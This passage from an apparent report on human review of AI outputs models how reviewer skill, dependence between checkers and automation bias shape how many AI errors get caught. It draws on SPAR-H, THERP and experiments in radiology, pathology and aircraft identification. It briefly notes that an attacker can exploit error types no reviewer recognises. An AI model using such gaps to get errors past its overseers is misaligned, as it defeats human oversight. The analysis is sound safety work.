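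In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz added committees to the comparison and weighed the gains from further evaluation against its cost. The committee of three does well in the ten-reviewer example, with fewer than seven mistakes per 1,000 outputs. Two strong reviewers can outvote the weak one, and one person's needless objection can't block a correct output. Requiring two approvals is better only when an error does more than about ten times the harm of a wrongful refusal. The committee's main drawback is that three people must read every output, which may use up most of the labour the AI system was meant to save.

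### People and steps in series

The weakest-link comparison fits a single reviewer much better than it fits a team. A single reviewer's catch rate is the product of the success rates at the four steps (notice, judge, decide, act), if each rate counts only the cases that passed the earlier steps. The steps don't need to be independent for this to hold.

For example, the reviewer who catches 40% of errors might notice 95% of them, judge 95% of those correctly, decide to intervene in 45% of those, and act in time in 98% of those. This person reads the outputs well but is reluctant to object. Noticing every error would raise the catch rate only to 42%, while intervening twice as often after a correct judgement would raise it to 80%. Another reviewer with the same catch rate might be ready to object but unable to see what is wrong. The catch rate alone doesn't show which of them needs better knowledge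 of the subject and which needs more support when they object.

The series is an imperfect description because, on a yes-or-no question, a reviewer can reverse a wrong answer for a bad reason and still be right. Such a lucky correction counts towards the catch rate even though the reviewer's judgement failed.

People can also work in series. Suppose that nine members of the team check outputs and refer any they doubt to the tenth, who alone can overrule the system. Suppose also that each person upholds justified objections at the same rate as they catch errors. If the weak reviewer has the final say, the team catches 40% of 90%, or 36%, of errors. If a strong reviewer has the final say and the weak one joins the other checkers, the team catches 76%. Both arrangements use the same ten people, so the average skill is the same. A department that gives the final say to its most senior member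 should therefore check that this person is good at recognising the system's errors.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic theory on work of this kind. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because cold made one type, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, a worker's skill is the share of a product's full value that, on average, survives their part of the work. The model assumes that mistakes are independent and that two mediocre workers can't replace one good one. Expected output rises with the product of everyone's skills, so small differences in skill become large differences in output. With ten tasks, workers who each preserve 95% of the value deliver about 60% of it, while workers who each preserve 90% deliver about 35%.

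Kremer shows that under these conditions it is best to group people of similar skill, because good work is worth most when nobody else spoils the product. He notes that when one worker is a backup for another, as with two pilots flying an aeroplane, it is instead best to pair the most skilled with the least skilled.

Both results carry over to review. Take four reviewers, two who catch 90% of errors and two who catch 40%, and suppose they work in pairs with equal caseloads:

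- If one member of each pair has to flag an error and the other has to confirm and correct it, pairs of equals catch 81% and 16%, an average of 48.5%. Mixed pairs catch only 36%.
- If either member can stop an error, pairs of equals miss 1% and 36%, an average of 18.5%. Mixed pairs miss only 6%.

A manager who wanted to catch the most errors would therefore pair reviewers of equal skill when one flags and the other corrects, and mix skill levels in the other workflow. But pairing equals leaves half the cases with a catch rate of 16%. Unlike the profit-maximising firms in Kremer's model, which have no reason to care which customers get the poor product, a hospital has reason to care which patients get the weaker review.

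### Errors that nobody recognises

So far each reviewer has had a single catch rate for all types of error. In practice, a reviewer may be very good at finding one type and unable to see another. For example, all twelve experts in Dong and colleagues' experiment missed the same mistake about cell division.

Suppose that 5% of the system's errors are a type that nobody on the ten-person team can recognise. The reviewers still catch 90% and 40% of errors overall, because they do slightly better on the rest. With one reviewer per output, the team misses 15% of errors, as before, and nobody's average reveals the problem. But with two approvals, it misses almost 6% instead of 2%. Even if all ten people checked every output and any one of them could stop it, 5% of errors would get through.

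The weak point here is a type of error, so replacing the least skilled reviewer with another strong one wouldn't remove it. The 5% figure also depends on the work the system is currently doing. If a hospital buys a new scanner that produces the unfamiliar error more often, the catch rate falls even though the reviewers are as good as before. An attacker who knows about the gap can target it every time.

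The least skilled reviewer is also harder to identify when reviewers are good at catching different types of error. Suppose that half the errors in an AI-written legal memo are false citations and half are mistakes in arithmetic. One reviewer catches 90% of the false citations and 10% of the arithmetic mistakes, and another does the reverse. Each catches 50% of the errors overall. If either reviewer can stop an error, together they catch 91% of each type. Two reviewers who each catch half of each type also catch 50% overall, but together they catch only 75%.

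A reviewer with a low overall catch rate may be the only person on the team who can recognise some rare and serious error. Removing that reviewer would then raise the team's average catch rate but leave no one to catch that error. To check for this, the team needs to measure each reviewer's catch rate for each type of error. It also needs test cases from outside the team, because its own records won't include errors that none of its members can recognise.

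### An average or a guarantee

Whether the weakest reviewer sets the limit also depends on what the safeguard is for. A hospital group that wants the fewest missed errors across all its patients should look at the total number missed. If each output goes to one randomly chosen reviewer, an extra error caught by a strong reviewer lowers that total as much as one caught by the weak reviewer, although the weak reviewer usually has more room to improve.

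A safeguard can also be a promise to each person it affects. A defendant whose judge accepts a wrong risk score gains nothing from the better judge in the next courtroom. If everyone is promised a competent review, the right measure is the minimum skill among reviewers, and a good average doesn't make up for a bad site. Random assignment is fairer than tying some defendants to a weak reviewer, because it gives them all the same chance of a good one. But in the ten-reviewer example, one person in ten still gets a reviewer who misses most errors.

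The minimum also matters for security, where people look for the easiest way through. A high average among border officers gives little protection if smugglers can learn which officer to approach. The border agency can hide who is on duty, assign travellers to desks at random and tell every desk about a refusal. Those steps move the result from the most lenient officer's level towards the average, without making anyone more skilled.

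Varian's analysis of liability leads to a similar distinction. When efforts add up, it is enough to hold responsible the one person who can prevent failures most cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, the law generally has to set a level of care and make anyone who falls below it pay for the failure. A minimum standard for reviewers would work in much the same way, with competence in place of care.

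The two aims can lead to different decisions about the same ten people. Bringing the weak reviewer up to 90% would cut the overall share of errors missed from 15% to 10%. Raising each of the other nine from 90% to about 95.6% would achieve the same reduction. But if each reviewer has their own site, the second plan would not help patients at the weak reviewer's site, where 60% of errors would still get through.

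## How safety engineering rates a human check

To estimate the risk of an accident at a nuclear power station, engineers need failure rates for the operators as well as for the pumps and valves. They estimate the operators' rates using human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people fail at a task, known as the human error probability. For a reviewer, this would be the miss rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer fails to stop.

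According to a training course from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), people ordinarily make one error in every 100 to 1,000 attempts. Exceptionally good performance can reduce this to one in 10,000 or even 100,000, while poor performance means failing at least one time in ten. Even the ordinary error rates are much higher than those of typical hardware, and the NRC considers it unrealistic to push them lower.

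### Turning experience into an error rate

SPAR-H is one of the methods the NRC uses most. An analyst first decides whether a task is diagnosis (working out what is happening) or action (carrying out a response). The basic error probability is 1% for diagnosis and 0.1% for action. The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and the organisation of the work. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 if the condition is normal. The NRC course lists these among others:

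| Condition | Multiplier for diagnosis | Multiplier for action |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience or training | 10 | 3 |
| High experience or training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High stress | 2 | 2 |
| Barely enough time | 10 | 10 |
| Missing or misleading instruments | 50 | 50 |

SPAR-H was designed for nuclear operators, but its arithmetic can also be tried on a person reviewing AI outputs. Judging whether an output is wrong is a kind of diagnosis, and rejecting it is an action. A reviewer with normal experience fails at one of these about 1.1% of the time. An inexperienced reviewer has a 10% chance of failing at the diagnosis and a 0.3% chance of failing at the action, or about 10.3% in total. A highly experienced reviewer fails about 0.55% of the time. Bringing an inexperienced reviewer up to normal experience therefore prevents about 17 times as many failures as making a normal reviewer highly experienced.

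Difficult conditions make the gap wider. Suppose the novice has barely enough time and is also under high stress for some other reason. (If the stress came only from the lack of time, counting both would count the same problem twice, which NRC guidance tells analysts to avoid.) The multipliers come to 10 × 10 × 2 = 200, which would make the chance of a wrong diagnosis 200%. When this happens, analysts use a correction that keeps the result below 100%. If *p* is the basic probability and *M* is the product of the multipliers:

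error probability = *pM* / (*p*(*M* − 1) + 1)

The novice then has about a 67% chance of making a wrong diagnosis. A reviewer with normal experience, under the same pressure, would have a 20% chance.

"Low" experience usually means less than six months of relevant experience or training, but the NRC doesn't treat this as a firm rule. Someone who has trained well for five months may be better qualified than someone who has trained occasionally for years. Training also counts as low if it leaves out the situation in question or if people rarely practice the skills. A radiologist with twenty years of practice but no exposure to an AI tool's typical failures could therefore get a low rating as an overseer of that tool. The rating would still be an analyst's opinion of the radiologist's preparation, made without measuring how many errors the radiologist catches.

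The largest multiplier in the table is for misleading instruments, a factor separate from the person's ability. They raise the chance of a wrong diagnosis to 50%, five times the figure for inexperience. A wrong AI output resembles a misleading instrument because it also gives the reviewer information that points to the wrong answer. The comparison probably overstates the risk when the reviewer has other evidence, such as the scan itself. It fits better when the reviewer sees only the AI's summary of a case.

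### How much credit an operator gets

Chemical plants often use a simpler method, layer-of-protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often something will start to go wrong, then multiplies that rate by each independent safeguard's chance of failing. Suppose a tank starts to overfill once every ten years. If an operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100, the tank will spill about once in 10,000 years.

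Analysts usually assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm at least one time in ten, however good the operator is. They accept a rate that low only if the alarm is clear and the operator has enough time to respond, a written procedure, and practice in using it. The response must also be independent of whatever caused the problem and of the other safeguards, and the plant must be able to test or audit it. Otherwise, the analysis should not count the response as a safeguard at all.

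For a reviewer, a failure rate of one in ten would mean catching 90% of errors. The experts in Dong and colleagues' experiment marked disagreement with only 44% of planted errors, so they wouldn't have qualified. The driver of the Uber test car would have failed on time alone, because the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. A reviewer who looks closely only at outputs the AI marks as doubtful would fail on independence, because the fault that produced the error may also suppress the warning.

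Nuclear analysts use similar limits for a first rough estimate, before deciding which human actions to examine more closely. For responses after an accident has begun, the NRC course sets a minimum failure probability of 0.1 for any one action and 0.05 for several in combination. If two actions each had a 0.1 probability of failing independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.01. The combined minimum is higher than that to allow for the chance that one mistake leads to another.

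Detailed analyses can use lower probabilities, but the NRC guidance suggests never going below one in 100,000 for a single human error. It gives the example of heart attacks, which kill men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour. An analyst who claims that an operator will fail only once in a million times has ignored the chance that the operator will collapse. Many other unlikely events also matter at that scale, and nobody can list them all.

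### When two checkers miss the same error

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. Engineers usually adjust this figure for dependence with formulas from THERP, the technique for human error-rate prediction. THERP treats two tasks as dependent if success or failure at one changes the chance of failure at the other, whether or not the same person does both. Swain and Guttmann (1980) presented a draft of the method in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final handbook followed in 1983.

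Let *N* be the second checker's miss rate when working independently. The formulas give the chance that the second checker misses an error that the first has missed. The last column assumes that the first checker's miss rate and *N* are both 10%.

| Dependence | Chance that the second checker also misses | With *N* = 10% | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
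| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Each formula is a weighted average. At high dependence, it is as if the second checker followed the first checker half the time and checked independently the other half. The second checker follows one time in seven at moderate dependence and one time in 20 at low dependence.

Dependence between checkers limits how much a better second checker helps. If the second checker's own miss rate falls from 10% to 1%, two independent checkers together miss a tenth as many errors as before. At high dependence, the share of errors that both miss falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. A hospital that hired an outstanding second reader would gain little if that person agreed with the first reader half the time without looking properly.

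The order of the checkers also matters when their judgments are dependent. Suppose a strong reviewer misses 10% of errors and a weak one misses 60%. If they work independently, 6% of errors get past both, whoever goes first. At high dependence, 8% get through if the strong reviewer goes first and 33% if the weak one does, which is more than three times what the strong reviewer would miss alone. The weak reviewer can cause this without any authority over the strong one, because the strong reviewer trusts outputs that a colleague has approved.

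A published THERP analysis illustrates what engineers expect from checkers. In it, workers connect emergency ventilation to a processing tank after an earthquake. The maintenance worker has a 0.3% chance of connecting the equipment wrongly. A second maintenance worker and a tank operator could each notice the mistake, but the analysts gave each of them a 50% chance of missing it. A flow gauge could also reveal it, but the operator has a 15% chance of missing what the gauge shows. Workers will therefore make the mistake and fail to catch it about once in 9,000 attempts. The two extra people together reduce the chance of an undetected mistake by a factor of four, and the gauge alone reduces it by a factor of almost seven. The gauge gives the workers new information, which a second person looking at the same connection may not have.

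### Sharing a wrong picture

Engineers disagree about how often to expect dependence. THERP assumes dependence between small steps such as pressing buttons and turning switches, so an analyst has to justify treating two steps as independent. Under the NRC guidance on SPAR-H, dependence is the exception for larger events, and two failures are dependent only if there is a psychological reason, usually that the operators misunderstand the situation and continue to do so.

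SPAR-H includes a rule that raises the dependence level for each extra checker, to at least moderate for one and at least high for the next. The NRC limits the rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator could affect the check. Dependence is likely if the two know and trust each other and the checker doesn't have to fill in a form. An analyst with a good reason can still choose a lower level.

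Two people reviewing the same AI output seem to fit the NRC's exception. The guidance quotes Spurgin, an expert on human reliability, who expects strong dependence when people base their diagnosis on the same indications. Its list of causes includes misleading feedback and a situation that resembles one the operators have often seen. Wrong AI output can create both conditions if it is worded as fluently and confidently as the correct outputs the reviewers have already approved.

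The type of error also affects how much a second reviewer helps. The NRC course uses the psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips, in which people understand the situation but do the wrong thing, and mistakes, in which they misunderstand it. A second reviewer can often spot a colleague's slip, such as clicking the wrong button. But if a persuasive explanation from the AI has misled the first reviewer, it may well mislead the second.

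Two reviewers can tend to miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that 10% of a system's errors come with a convincing explanation, and that each reviewer misses 55% of those and 5% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 10%. If their judgements are independent on any given output, they both miss about 30% of the convincing errors and 0.25% of the others. Overall, 3.3% of errors get past both reviewers, more than three times the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

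In blind independent review, the second reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's verdict. If this cut the second reviewer's miss rate on the convincing errors to 25%, the pair would miss 1.6% of errors instead of 3.3%. Hiding only the first reviewer's verdict wouldn't achieve this, because both reviewers would still have read the same explanation.

Under blind review, both reviewers can still miss the same error. Some cases are hard for anyone, and people with the same training often have the same gaps, as with the cell-division mistake in Dong and colleagues' experiment. Blind review also takes longer because the second reviewer has to do the original task from the beginning, which may take minutes for a head scan but could take days for a long legal memo.

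### Second checks in practice

Breast screening shows that a second reading can work. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement. In 2008, Taylor and Potts pooled studies of double reading and found that this arrangement detected more cancers than a single reader and recalled fewer women for further tests.

Double checks of medicines have a weaker record. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines in a children's hospital. The hospital required two nurses to check many of the doses, but they rarely checked independently. Usually one nurse told the other something the second nurse should have worked out separately, such as the result of a calculation. Error rates were not clearly lower for doses that got the required double check. The nurses did too few independent checks to show whether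 those would have worked.

The closest evidence to AI review comes from aviation. In 2001, Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator to see whether a second crew member protects against automation bias. Two-person crews still showed the bias and did not do clearly better than pilots flying alone. After a false automated warning of an engine fire, some pilots remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. Two pilots watching the same displays are much like two reviewers reading the same AI output, although a cockpit crew also has to fly the aeroplane and talk to each other.

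In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan, writing about guards at nuclear sites, made an argument similar to Cheng's. Extra guards may leave the work to each other, one of them may be willing to betray the site, and managers who trust the extra protection may take greater risks. Like Cheng, Sagan does not establish how common these problems are.

Shirking does more damage when checkers are already dependent. If a careful reviewer misses 10% of errors, two independent reviewers would each have to miss about 32% before the pair did no better than one careful reviewer. At high dependence, that figure falls to about 17%, so a department could lose the whole benefit of its second reviewer through a small loss of care that nobody noticed.

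### Swiss cheese and the weakest link

Reason's best-known idea is the Swiss cheese model of accidents. Each defence, such as an alarm, a procedure or a human check, is a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move over time. A hazard causes an accident only when it passes through a hole in every slice. Some holes are "active failures" by the people doing the work, such as a nurse who misreads a label. Others are "latent conditions" that managers and designers created earlier, such as two drugs in nearly identical packaging.

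The Swiss cheese model treats safeguards as a parallel system, like a team in which any reviewer can stop an error. Unlike a weakest-link system, it fails only if every safeguard, or slice, fails, so even a slice full of holes can stop some errors. If the holes are in unrelated places, the overall miss rate is the product of the slices' miss rates.

But several checks may share the same weakness. If ten reviewers read the same misleading explanation, they may all miss the same error, and adding an eleventh won't fix that. A single management decision can also create what Reason calls latent conditions, which weaken several checks at once. A hospital that shortens the time allowed per scan makes both readers less reliable, and one that buys a second AI tool built on the same model as the first may gain little protection.

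The weakest-link model still fits better where a submitter can try one reviewer after another, or where a hospital has only one reviewer. Reason's model is useful for looking for missing or overlapping defences, but it isn't quantitative, so a hospital can't use it to estimate whether two reviewers share 2% of their misses or 50%.

### Using these numbers for AI review

The multipliers in SPAR-H look more exact than they are. They are based on THERP, and it is unclear where the data behind THERP's own multipliers came from. Analysts who applied THERP to the same tasks have also reached very different results, sometimes because they broke the task into different steps. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, consider SPAR-H reliable and easy to use. For its newer method, IDHEAS-G, the NRC has collected data from nuclear operations, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments,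 along with expert judgement.

Even good nuclear data would be a doubtful guide to AI review. A control-room operator works with known equipment, detailed procedures and instruments that are usually independent of one another. An AI system may change every few months, and its errors can look exactly like its correct answers. Dong and colleagues' experts failed to flag 56% of planted errors, whereas SPAR-H's basic error rate for diagnosis is 1%. The two figures measure different tasks, but the gap is too large to use the nuclear figure as a default.

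A single error probability also covers only the errors a reviewer misses. To tell whether review helps, an analyst would need to estimate separately how often the reviewer overrides correct decisions.

The relative sizes of the multipliers are probably more useful than the probabilities they produce. They are a reason to look at inexperience, shortage of time and misleading displays before trying to make good reviewers outstanding. The THERP formulas are also useful for testing a plan. If two approvals are worth having only when the reviewers are independent, an organisation should check that independence before relying on the approvals.

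It can do this by giving both reviewers the same set of seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. Suppose there are 200 seeded errors and each reviewer, working separately, misses 20. If their misses were independent, about two errors would get past both. If ten get past both, the second reviewer has missed half of what the first missed, which is close to THERP's high dependence. The pair's joint miss rate is then 5%, and a safety case that assumed 1% would understate it by a factor of five.

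## How reviewers differ, and how wrong AI advice affects them

The invented team in the earlier examples had nine reviewers who caught 90% of errors and one who caught 40%. Real reviewers differ too, but the size of the differences is hard to measure, and weak reviewers are hard to identify in advance.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how well nine radiologists could find aneurysms on 20 brain scans. Aneurysms are bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed around the brain. Without AI, three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience found 69% of the aneurysms and correctly cleared about 81% of the patients who had none. Three board-certified radiologists found 97% and correctly cleared about 70%, and three specialist neuroradiologists found 94% and correctly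 cleared about 88%.

The board-certified radiologists found the most aneurysms but also raised the most false alarms, so neither figure alone is enough to rank the groups. The measure of ability from signal detection theory, *d*′, combines both figures and is roughly 1.4 for the residents, 2.4 for the board-certified radiologists and 2.7 for the specialists. Each group had only three people, so one unusual reader could have changed the order.

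### Experience and measured skill

A hospital can learn a radiologist's experience from a CV, but it has to test the radiologist to measure skill. Among the nine readers in the aneurysm study, those with more years of neuroradiology tended to be more accurate, read faster and give fewer unsure answers. Their experience ranged from six months to 14 years, a range so wide that a link between experience and skill is unsurprising. The study is weaker evidence about a department where everyone has at least ten years. Even across this wide range, the specialists found no more aneurysms than the board-certified radiologists, although they raised fewer false alarms.

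Luck can also be mistaken for skill. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Before the main task, everyone practised on five pictures of aircraft, deciding from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets averaged 77% correct and the public 52%, barely better than guessing.

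Individual scores had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points among the cadets and 25 among the public, but much of this variation could be luck, because the test had only five questions. People of identical ability would have a standard deviation of about 19 points at the cadets' average score and 22 at the public's. If the questions were equally hard, the standard deviation in ability was about 13 points among the cadets and 11 among the public, so a cadet who got three aircraft right may be as good as one who got all five.

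Working with an AI system improves a person's ability to oversee it only if they learn from its mistakes. In a 2026 study in PLOS Digital Health, 223 physicians failed to learn from outcomes that contradicted an AI. Many reviewers never find out how a case ended, so they have even less to learn from.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an often-cited experiment on experience and wrong advice, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for describing breast findings and helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for every mammogram, but the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

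According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal, the staged software appeared to load each mammogram, evaluate it and display a heatmap of its findings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was correct, experience made almost no difference. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, these rates fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to needless tests.

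Thomas Dratsch, the lead author, had expected wrong suggestions to mislead the less experienced readers, but was surprised that they also affected radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of practice. The very experienced group caught more than twice as many of the AI's errors as the inexperienced group but still misjudged over half of them. Everyone in this experiment was weak, unlike in the invented team, which had one weak reviewer and nine strong ones. A hospital that replaced all its inexperienced readers with very experienced ones would therefore still have a poor safeguard.

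Only five of the 27 radiologists were very experienced, so the 45.5% is a rough estimate. The study also can't show who was the weakest reader within a group. Each radiologist saw only 12 wrong suggestions, so luck alone could produce standard deviations of 11 to 14 points in individual scores on them. The observed standard deviations in the three groups were 14, 12 and 9 points.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided score to compare with. The drop from about 80% to 20% therefore combines the effect of the advice with any difference in difficulty between the 12 mammograms and the rest. Difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the 60-point drop, but it may explain some of it.

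### The same cases with right and wrong advice

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, controlled for case difficulty by making two versions of every case. They used ChatGPT to write 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked and edited. One version of each report included a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk, and the other included an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents each saw every case once, some with the sensible estimate and some with the wrong one, and recommended what to do next.

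Ten residents in their first three years of training made correct recommendations 77.3% of the time with the right estimate and 45.3% with the wrong one. The other ten, who were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging, were correct 90.7% and 89.3% of the time, so the wrong estimates had almost no effect on them. In the cancer cases, where a wrong estimate made the patient look safer than she was, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

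The junior residents partly noticed the AI's errors. On a five-point scale, their typical confidence in the AI fell from 4 to 3 when its estimate was wrong, while the senior residents' confidence fell from 5 to 1. A junior resident who doubts the AI but doesn't know the right answer has little else to rely on. Even when the AI's estimate was correct, the junior residents put only 44% of the cancer cases in the right BI-RADS category. Some of their errors therefore came from a lack of knowledge and would have happened without the AI.

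The scores from both experiments can go into the earlier formula for when review reduces errors. Here the catch rate, *h*, is the share of cases a group got right after wrong advice, and the false override rate, *f*, is the share it got wrong after correct advice. The last column of the table gives the threshold, *f*/(*h* + *f*).

| Reviewers | Right after correct advice | Right after wrong advice | Review helps if the AI is wrong more than |
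|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram readers, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% of the time |
| Mammogram readers, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Mammogram readers, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |
| Residents, years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 33% |
| Residents, years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 9% |

The purported AI in the mammogram experiment was wrong on 30% of the main set. By this estimate, only the very experienced readers improved on it, getting about 71% of the mammograms right compared with 70% for the AI alone. The inexperienced readers got about 62% right, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion.

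The thresholds would probably be lower with a more reliable system, because reviewers would learn to override it less. Some of the "errors" after correct advice may also not matter to the patient, because a radiologist who picks a neighbouring BI-RADS category may still recommend the same care.

Fourth- and fifth-year residents (last row) coped with wrong advice far better than radiologists with more than 15 years of practice (third row), probably because their task was easier. The radiologists had to find the abnormality in a mammogram, while the residents read a written report that already described it. The wrong estimates shown to the residents were also far from the truth, so someone who understood the report could see that the number didn't fit. A reviewer's catch rate depends on the errors and the evidence as well as on the person, so a hospital can't assume that a rate measured on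 one task will hold for another.

The residents' experiment also had weaknesses. The two radiologists who approved the fictional cases also decided which answers were correct, and there were no real patient outcomes to check those answers against. The senior residents had both more years of training and the breast rotation, so the results don't show which of the two made them less affected by wrong AI advice.

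### False alarms and missed findings

Kim and colleagues used a commercial AI tool and mistakes it had actually made. On ten of their 20 scans, the tool had raised at least one false alarm, such as marking a loop in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. The other ten contained real aneurysms that the tool had found, with no false alarms. Each radiologist read half of the scans with the tool's marks and half without. At least four weeks later, they read all 20 again with the halves swapped, so each radiologist read every scan both with and without the marks.

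For each false alarm, the radiologists rated how likely an aneurysm was at that spot. In 19 of 30 ratings without the tool, the residents were certain there was no aneurysm. With the tool, that number fell to seven. It fell from 18 to 14 for the board-certified radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance, and stayed at 19 for the specialists. The residents also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 false alarms with the tool, up from nine without it.

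The least experienced readers were again the easiest to mislead, but they also gained the most from the tool. The share of aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, or 11 more detections across the three readers. They also recommended 12 more MRI scans that patients didn't need. They did not recommend catheter angiography, a more invasive test, any more often. Many hospitals would accept the extra scans in return for the extra detections, because a missed aneurysm can be fatal.

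The specialists' result, unchanged at 19, is encouraging, but it comes from three people and ten scans. Some of the radiologists also described pressure unrelated to skill. Two said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. The experiment carried no such legal risk. Another pointed out that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear that the AI found something, and that the radiologist then has to justify disagreeing.

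The researchers selected scans to include the tool's true findings and false alarms, but didn't look for aneurysms it had missed. Many of their radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the tool to find nearly everything, so they weren't much concerned about misses. That assumption could be dangerous. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye movements may explain the drop, since readers were less likely to look directly at the cancer and looked at it for less time.

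The three specialists who ignored false alarms might have done worse with misses, and a test made up only of false alarms would not show whether they would.

### Giving up a correct answer

The mammogram and resident experiments measured how often people were right after they saw the AI's advice. Other researchers have recorded people's answers both before and after seeing the advice, which shows how often it leads someone to abandon a correct answer.

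Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half the images. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, because some genetic tests need at least that share of tumour cells to work reliably.

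In 67 of the 560 assessments, the participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The 38 mistakes are 7% of all assessments, but that figure understates how easily wrong advice persuaded people, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start. In those cases, the AI could not have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

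On average, though, the AI brought estimates closer to the truth. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results can hold because an estimate can get much more accurate without crossing the 25% line, and a small change near the line can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some of the 67 changes may also have been ordinary inconsistency, which can't be ruled out because nobody repeated the task without AI.

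Half the assessments had a ten-second countdown. People gave up correct answers 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But the mistakes were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 points from the truth, compared with 19 points without the countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average was 0.51. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those with over 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five, although only two people had under five years.

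The scale measures how far people moved toward the advice, whether it was good or bad, so a lower score doesn't show that someone judged the advice better. If experienced people move less, they will resist more errors but also reject more correct estimates. The participants seemed reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their own, regardless of which was correct.

### Cadets and the public

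The West Point experiment used aircraft pictures again, now with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. People gave an answer, received advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct. In the five easier rounds, all the identifying features were at least partly visible, so people could check the advice themselves.

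In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds where the advice was correct. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. By either measure, the public was a little over twice as likely to be misled.

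Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and high-stakes decisions may be the reason, but they don't claim to have proved it. Other differences between the cadets and the public could also have contributed. The cadets had chosen military careers and had a professional reason to care about telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. They took part in 2025, while the public had done so in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. The public sample also came from nine countries.

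Neither people's practice scores nor their background in AI predicted whether wrong advice would mislead them. Skill at the task may still protect against wrong advice, because most of the variation in the practice scores was probably luck, which left the study little chance of detecting an effect of skill. A longer practice test would have made such an effect easier to detect.

The experiment also described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing" and others as still in testing. Cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time for advisers described as well tested and 4.6% for the others, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Paying attention to testing is a good habit in real life, but it couldn't help in this experiment because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong.

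### Rejecting correct advice

A reviewer can also do harm by ignoring a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

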